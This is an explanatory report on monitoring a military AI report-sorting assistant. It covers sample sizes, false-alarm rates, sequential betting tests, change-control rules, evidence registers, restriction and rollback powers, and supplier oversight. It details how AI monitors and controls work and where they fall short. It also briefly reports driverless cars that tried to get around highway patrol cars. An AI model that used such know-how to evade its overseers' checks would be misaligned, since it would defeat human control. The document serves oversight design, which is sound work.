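| Two | 19.4% | 23.3% |
| Three or more (alarm) | 7.0% | 61.7% |

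The alarm catches a rise to 30% in about 62% of weeks, which is respectable for such a small sample. It also goes off in 7% of weeks when nothing has changed. The chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.93 multiplied by itself 52 times, or about 2%. The headquarters is therefore almost certain to have at least one false alarm a year, and should expect three or four. (The number of urgent reports in the sample will also vary from week to week. Allowing for this changes the 7% to 8% and the 62% to 58%.)

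A stricter alarm doesn't solve the problem. If it takes four misses to set off the alarm, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1.3% a week but is still 49% over a year, and the alarm now detects a rise in the miss rate to 30% in only 35% of weeks. If it takes five misses, the chance of a false alarm over a year is about 8%, but the alarm detects the same rise in only 15% of weeks.

### Finding more urgent reports

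Only 10 of the 500 reports in the weekly sample help measure how often the assistant misses urgent ones. The headquarters can learn more from the same amount of reading by oversampling, which means deliberately choosing more of the cases likely to be informative.

Suppose 5,000 reports arrive each week and 100 are urgent. A crude filter, perhaps a list of words such as "casualty" and "leak", picks out 500 reports that include 80 of the urgent ones. Staff read 250 of these and 250 of the remaining 4,500, both chosen at random. Their sample contains about 41 urgent reports, compared with about 10 in a sample of the same size drawn at random from all 5,000.

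It no longer resembles the week's reports, so the headquarters has to weight what it finds. Each report from the filtered group stands for two reports, and each of the others stands for 18:

estimated misses in the week = 2 × (misses found in the filtered group) + 18 × (misses found in the rest)

A single miss among the rest adds 18 to the estimate, so the estimate will vary a lot from week to week. Those 250 reports are still worth reading, because otherwise nobody would see the urgent reports that both the filter and the assistant fail to recognize, and those may be the most dangerous.

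The alarm can use only the filtered group's 40 or so urgent reports each week, while the staff track the weighted estimate over several months. If the group's miss rate is normally 10%, an alarm set at 10 or more misses a week will go off falsely in about 0.5% of weeks, so about 23% of years will have at least one false alarm. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the alarm will go off in about 80% of weeks.

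### Tests that allow repeated looks

Even a good test, if run weekly, has 52 chances a year to raise a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this problem by keeping a running total of the evidence and limiting false alarms however often anyone checks the results.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim. The headquarters starts with an imaginary dollar. It multiplies the total by 3 for each urgent report in the weekly random sample that the assistant missed, and by 7/9 for each one it caught. These numbers compare how likely each outcome is at a miss rate of 30% and at 10%. If the miss rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

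0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so the bet makes no money on average, and if the miss rate is lower it loses. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the total *ever* reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The headquarters raises an alarm at $20. If the miss rate is 30% from the start, this takes a little over 20 urgent reports on average, or about two weeks at 10 a week.

If the miss rate stays at 10% for six months, the total will shrink to almost nothing. If the rate then rose to 30%, the total would take about five months to recover and reach $20. The headquarters could instead start a new bet every three months and accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, or at most 20% a year. A rise late in one period might still go unnoticed until the next bet began.

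*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general version, which compares the scores of an original model and a current one. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which differences to bet on. One of the paper's examples is a regulator that can reach a model it has certified only through an API, a position close to an authorizing official's.

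They removed the safety training from three open-weight models and used the test to check whether the toxicity of the answers had changed. It detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 answers, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Users can also set a tolerance so that small shifts don't raise an alarm. This makes the test more useful to an official than one that reacts to any change, but somebody still has to decide how much change is acceptable. The test also needs a score for every answer, which software can supply for toxicity but not for urgency.

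### What official guidance covers

NIST's March 2026 monitoring report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. In it, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds. The most relevant here is functionality, or whether a system continues to work as intended. The report mostly catalogs problems. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, questioned how to establish a baseline for performance, and saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review. The report leaves open how often to monitor, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

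An official who wanted to know whether 500 reports a week was enough would not find the answer there. No general document could answer that, because the right number depends on how rare urgent reports are and how large a rise the headquarters needs to catch. But NIST could explain how to calculate it, and participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. That strengthens the case for frequent security checks, but it doesn't set a method for measuring a miss rate. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

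### Classified and disconnected networks

Another participant in the NIST workshops asked how to monitor AI in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks. Rao and colleagues record the question but don't answer it.

On such a network, checking the model's identity is easier than measuring its behavior. The supplier can't replace the model remotely, so the headquarters can hash each delivery when it arrives and at regular intervals afterwards. To measure behavior, people with the right clearances have to read and label the reports, and they may be the same duty staff who are already short of time. Fresh test reports and newly published attacks also have to pass a security review before anyone can bring them in. Results from the supplier's public service are of limited help because the classified copy may have different filters, settings and serving software, so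 the headquarters should run its first test on the classified copy.

The results can also be more sensitive than the assistant, because an adversary could exploit a list of the urgent reports the assistant missed. The headquarters may have to keep that list from the supplier, and even from some of its own engineers, which makes the cause of the misses harder to find. The operator of the betting test needs to know only how many urgent reports the assistant caught and how many it missed, and the headquarters may be able to share those two numbers even when it can't share the reports.

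## How test results could change an authorization

Suppose the weekly sample shows that the assistant now misses 30% of urgent reports. The duty staff know the same day, but the authorization stays in force until somebody with power over it acts. An ordinary ATO already has an expiry date and an official who can revoke it. To link the weekly sample to the authorization, the headquarters also needs a record of the configuration it tested, an expiry date for the evidence, and a list of reassessment triggers. Each trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that requires somebody to review the evidence or the authorization. While the official decides, somebody on duty needs the power to restrict the assistant, go back to an earlier version or stop it.

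### Which changes reopen an approval

The main trigger in current practice is a "significant" change, a term whose meaning the manager in Carroll's drone program had to guess. NIST's 2018 framework describes it as a change likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new operating system or application, but these count only if they have that effect, so the program has to judge the effect first. Because the definition covers only security and privacy, a new model that misses twice as many urgent reports might not count.

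The Department of Defense has a more specific rule for weapons. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. Four of those five items concern how, where and against whom the military uses the weapon, so the rule covers changes in the weapon's use and surroundings as well as in its software. The military services and the department's testing offices must also monitor for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

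The rule doesn't apply to the assistant, which isn't a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as part of a weapon, which would bring many more model updates under the directive. It is hard to tell how well the rule works. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, points out that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" and quotes a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review under the previous version. The five items come from the directive's January 2023 text. In June 2026 the president ordered that it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

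The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

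The headquarters could borrow this idea in June by asking the official to approve the assistant together with a class of later edits. For example, engineers might be allowed to add explanations of new abbreviations to the instructions if the edited version still misses no more than 20 of the 200 urgent reports in the January test. An edit that failed would go back to the official, so nobody would have to argue about whether it was significant. This plan works less well for a supplier's new model, because the headquarters can't describe in advance what the supplier will change. It also can't cover a change nobody foresaw, such as units starting to dictate their reports.

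The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar exemption for planned changes. The provider of a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the assistant either.

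FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for US federal agencies, relies more on providers giving notice of changes. Under rules published in 2025, the provider classifies its own changes. It doesn't need to give special notice of routine changes, but it must report "adaptive" ones afterwards and announce "transformative" ones beforehand. Only a change in the service's security category requires a new assessment.

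| Rule | What reopens the approval | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ATO | A "significant" change to security or privacy | Anything the program judges less than significant |
| Autonomous weapons | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or countermeasures | A difference within the original approval |
| FDA | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A change that follows an authorized plan |
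| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the purpose | A change planned in the original assessment |
| FedRAMP | A change in security category | Other changes, with notice of the larger ones |

Under all of these rules, someone must judge whether a change is "significant" or "substantial" before deciding whether it needs a test, but with a model it usually takes a test to find out what the change does. The headquarters can avoid this problem by running a small test after every change and using the result to decide whether a bigger one is necessary.

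For example, engineers could run the old and new versions on the 1,000 January reports and count the disagreements. If there were only 10, but all were urgent reports that the old version caught and the new one missed, misses would rise from 20 to 30, a 50% increase. So the engineers should check the urgent reports separately. The rule might be that they refer a version to the official if it has more than five new misses among the 200 urgent reports. Five is only an example, and the headquarters would have to choose its own threshold, but a fixed number is easy to apply.

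### A register of evidence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) sets out a fuller scheme for deciding which results a change affects. Srivastava is an independent researcher and one of the two people who developed the decay formula for evidence.

Each test result gets an entry in a register. The entry records the claim that the result supports, the exact configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the uncertainty and an owner. It also has a review date, an optional expiry date, and a note of whether the authorization depends on the result. Finally, somebody lists the parts of the system on which the result depends and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a part changes, somebody classes the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one, and a table gives the consequence:

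| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. "Retest" means the old result can support the existing authorization until a stated deadline, but not any new decision. "Invalid" means the result no longer supports the claim.

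The register for the assistant might have three entries, each of which depends equally on the instructions and the model. Suppose an engineer adds two sentences to the instructions, which everyone considers a minor edit. A few months later, the supplier releases a major new model.

| Evidence | Dependency | Minor edit to the instructions | Major model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| January sorting test | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
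| Check on how many missed reports the staff find later | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Scan of the servers' software | Peripheral | No effect | Review |

After the edit, the headquarters can keep using the assistant while it repeats the sorting test, but it can't cite the January result to extend the assistant to a second headquarters. After the model update, the claim about the miss rate becomes "unresolved". A missed report could lead to a death, and R-BED does not allow normal operation while a claim with such serious consequences is unresolved. The sensible course is to stay on the old model until the new one has passed, which is possible only if the headquarters, not the supplier, decides when to switch.

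This improves on a single "last assessed" date because it separates the results that a change has undermined from those it hasn't affected. But it would make a lot of work for the official, who has to review the authorization whenever a change means that a result supporting it needs a retest, even if the change is only two sentences about abbreviations. A preapproved plan like the FDA's would reduce that work, since the official could agree in advance that the authorization stands if the retest goes well.

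The table also gives no way to judge how big a change is. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short was only a line or two, and many people would have called it a patch. Under the table, even a result that depended critically on the instructions would have needed only a review, and a reviewer would probably have seen nothing wrong with that instruction. Anthropic later ran broader tests and found a 3% drop. The number of changed answers is a better measure of a change's size than the number of changed words or the supplier's version number.

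Small changes also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not model this, and leaves organizations to set their own limit on accumulated patches. Suppose the engineers edit the instructions 12 times in a year, and each edit causes the assistant to miss one more of the 200 urgent reports. Reviewers are unlikely to object to a single extra miss, so every edit passes. By the end of the year the assistant misses 32 reports, or 16%, up from 20. The headquarters can avoid this by comparing each version with January's instead of the previous one.

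Before a test, R-BED also requires an organization to set the highest failure rate it will tolerate, and the claim passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is at or below that rate. The headquarters saw its January result before deciding that one miss in ten was tolerable. If it had set a 10% limit in advance, the assistant would have failed, because the interval reached about 15%. To pass with 200 urgent reports, the assistant could have missed no more than 11. A bigger test wouldn't have helped much, because an assistant that really misses 10% is unlikely to produce an interval that stays at or below 10%. The headquarters would have needed a better assistant or an honest statement that it could tolerate a 15% miss rate.

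Nobody has tested whether any of this leads to better decisions. The register exists only as a demonstration script, which Srivastava ran on an invented customer-service agent with invented test results. The entries in the table are illustrative defaults. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to check, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

### Approvals that expire with their evidence

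In R-BED, an authorization can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If the headquarters decides the January test is valid for one year, the official who signs in June can grant seven months at most, instead of three years. A package that has waited more than a year in the queue couldn't be authorized until somebody repeated the test. That would be hard on programs with long waits, but it would at least make the harm the queue does visible.

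It would also tempt people to leave out the expiry date, which is optional. An official could prevent this by refusing any package whose main performance result has no expiry date.

The harder objection is workload. R-BED's strictest level of monitoring limits an authorization to 90 days. An official with 300 systems on three-year authorizations has about 100 renewals a year, or two a week. If every authorization lasted 90 days, the official would have about 1,200 a year, or 23 a week. Carroll argues that the shortage of people who understand the technology, the threats, the mission and the rules already produces "compliance theater". The extra renewals would add to it.

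Automatic renewal removes the workload, but it can again extend an authorization when nobody has looked at the evidence. It is more defensible if an authorization renews automatically only when every result it depends on is current and within its limit, no alarm is open, and no retest is overdue. The official would review all the other renewals, plus a few of the automatic ones chosen at random. If one renewal in ten needed attention, the official would have about two of those a week, the same number as before.

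The testing also takes time. At a minute a report, reading the weekly sample of 500 takes more than eight hours, before anyone checks an apparent miss. That seems reasonable for reports about casualties but excessive for an assistant that summarizes meetings. When an organization can't fund all the monitoring its systems need, Srivastava would have it fund the most serious risks first and give a governance committee a list of what it has left out. Large organizations sometimes reclassify the remaining systems as low risk instead of reporting the gap.

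### Who can restrict, roll back or stop

An official who can only approve or revoke will hesitate to act on one week of bad results, because they may be due to chance and revoking the assistant's authorization would force the staff to sort every report by hand. Srivastava allows five decisions: deploy the system, restrict it, escalate to a higher authority, fix it before extending its use, or stop it. Restriction is often the most useful for the assistant, because the staff can keep using its urgent flags while also reading, within the hour, the reports it marks as routine.

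But the restriction has to address the harm. Using the assistant on only 5% of reports would reduce the number missed, but each report it handled would be as likely to be missed as before. Under R-BED, such a limit isn't enough when an unresolved claim has serious consequences. There must also be a safeguard outside the model, with evidence that it works. Having staff read the routine pile would qualify if the headquarters had measured how many missed reports they find that way.

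Rolling back to the previous version works when the new version caused the problem. It doesn't help with dictated reports, which the old version may handle just as badly, and it isn't possible if the supplier has retired the old model. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, includes procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also recommends setting conditions for retiring a system automatically. A team can include both in its plan without deciding who is allowed to use them outside working hours.

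One way to settle that is to let many people narrow the assistant's use but only the authorizing official widen it again.

| What happens | What changes at once | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| One weekly alarm | Staff read the routine pile within the hour | Duty officer |
| Two alarms in four weeks | Staff read every report as it arrives and treat the labels as suggestions | Duty officer |
| A new version fails its test | The previous version comes back | Engineers |
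| A retest deadline passes | Staff read every report as it arrives | Nobody, because it is automatic |
| Somebody wants to lift a restriction | Nothing until there is a new result | Authorizing official |

This protects the official's time, since most alarms never reach the official. Two alarms in four weeks would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. The arrangement also helps when a duty officer ignores an alarm because the last three were false. If nobody answers within a day, the first restriction takes effect automatically, and anyone who wants to dismiss the alarm has to sign a statement explaining why it was false. For this assistant, a false alarm means a few hours of extra reading. Automatic restriction would be a much worse idea for a system that people rely on to defend themselves, because switching it off by mistake could be as dangerous as leaving it on.

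Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making such adjustments in software, so that an AI agent's permissions depend on the evidence that currently applies. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's tests cover certain market conditions. When a severe disruption takes the market outside those conditions, the agent loses some permissions, perhaps moving from live trading to recommendations only, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy. It can regain those permissions when new evidence justifies them.

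Shajari also deals with decisions made just before the change. Each authorization carries a version number, which goes up whenever the agent's permissions change. If a trade is approved under version 41 and is still waiting when the number reaches 42, the software rejects it and the agent has to ask again. The equivalent at the headquarters would be to pull back reports the assistant had filed as routine an hour before a restriction and have somebody read them.

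So far, Shajari has tested this only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The software also can't respond to a change that nobody measures. If no one tracks how many reports are dictated, the assistant will keep its permissions even when that number changes.

### Approvals tied to behavior in use

Two decisions from autumn 2026 show regulators adjusting how much an AI system may do on its own. On October 5, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

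An ATO usually gives a system its full scope on the first day, when there is least evidence from use. In Utah the system has to build up a record first. If physicians find no serious errors among *n* patients, and would have noticed any that occurred, then the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That limit is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those limits may be good enough for acne creams, but they would be alarming for a drug that can kill in the wrong combination. A count of patients also needs rules for how many errors send the system back a stage and whether a new model has to start again at the first patient. Without the second rule, evidence from 500 patients treated with one model could be used to loosen the supervision of another.

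California, by contrast, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but that its cars were still operating on city streets a week later.

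Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if that average is right, it may provide little evidence about how the cars behave when a freeway is closed for construction. California didn't have to dispute the average to act, and it acted even though Waymo says no injuries resulted. It stopped the service only in the setting where the problems had occurred.

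The headquarters would find it harder to do the same, because an urgent report in the routine pile looks like all the others until somebody reads it. Driverless cars inside a construction closure are easy to notice, and the highway patrol was there to see them.

### Keeping the whole argument current

TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes how to repeat an assessment while a system is in use. It calls the method "continuous auditing-based conformity assessment". An organization turns each requirement into something it can measure, sets limits, gathers evidence from the running system, and repeats the assessment in cycles. It can do this for its own purposes or with an outside assessor. For the assistant, the requirement "finds urgent reports reliably" would become a limit on the share of urgent reports it misses, checked on a schedule.

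Automatically updated figures suit claims like that one, but an audit of the miss rate wouldn't show whether the staff still read the routine pile carefully.

A safety case can expose this gap because it sets out every claim, the reasons for believing it, and the evidence for each reason. If "the staff find the misses" is one of the claims, a reviewer can see that nobody has produced evidence for it since January. Lee and colleagues propose three tools for keeping safety cases current. The first helps the developer write the case and updates it after each round of design or testing. The second helps a government body or accredited outsider check that the case is complete and the evidence genuine. The third is a registry that stores the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes.

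Automatic updates carry some risk because software can correctly change a figure from 10% to 12% but leave in place the paragraph explaining why 10% was acceptable. Someone who didn't write the argument should reread it whenever a number passes its limit or the model changes.

Parts of this arrangement already exist in American defense policy. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the software instruction that took effect in September, has testers accept automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence, if the data are realistic enough. It also has the department's research office set data standards so that a release pipeline's output can feed into risk management. Harper reports that organizations must verify an AI system's performance benchmarks before they deploy it and monitor them continuously afterwards. An organization could meet both duties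 by collecting and displaying excellent data, but the data will affect the authorization only if someone writes down which result sends it back to the official.

### Suppliers and independent testers

A register of evidence is useful only if someone tells the headquarters when a component changes. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed for suppliers they can't do without.

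This is much stronger than a request for notice, because it gives the government a veto. But "materially" is no clearer than "significant", and the supplier will usually be the first to decide whether its change qualifies. OpenAI, for example, thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be fairly subtle. FedRAMP's providers also classify their own changes.

A better contract would require the supplier to report every change to the model, its standing instructions, its filters and its serving software, whether or not the supplier thinks it matters. The supplier would also have to keep the old version available while the headquarters tested the new one. A computer could read the notices, rerun the January test after each one, and alert an engineer only if the answers changed too much. This would address suppliers' possible objection that so many notices would overwhelm their customers. The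 tests for detecting unannounced changes would show whether the supplier was reporting every change, although a change of hardware can also trigger them.

Award fees may also encourage suppliers to send prompt and accurate change notices. Carroll suggests such fees for contractors that respond quickly to security threats, and an agency could offer them for change notices too. Without them, a supplier that reports every change gives its customers more reasons to complain than one that doesn't.

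The supplier also shouldn't be the only one to grade a new version. Srivastava ranks evidence by how independent the people who produced it are from those who build or run the system. Results from the team that builds or operates the system rank lowest, followed by those from a separate team under the same management, an independent office in the same organization, and finally an outsider with no commercial interest in the outcome. The supplier's benchmark scores are in the lowest rank. The January test is too if the headquarters' own assistant team ran it, because that team wants the tool to work and chose the reports.

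When a failure could cause serious harm, R-BED requires some evidence from outside that team, and an approver who neither evaluated the system nor is responsible for the work it supports. That could conflict with DoD's preference for authorizing officials from the organizations that will use the systems. A senior officer responsible for the headquarters' work understands the harm a missed report can cause, but also has to find the extra staff hours if the assistant is withdrawn. To avoid this conflict, the official could come from the same service but not be in charge of that headquarters.

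Independent testing of military systems is slow to arrange because outsiders need clearances and have to learn what makes a report urgent. The duty staff could therefore keep labeling the weekly sample, while an independent office relabels part of it every few months and keeps its own set of test reports that neither the supplier nor the engineers have seen. Keeping those reports secret matters as much as the office's independence, because even an outside team would learn little from rerunning a leaked test.
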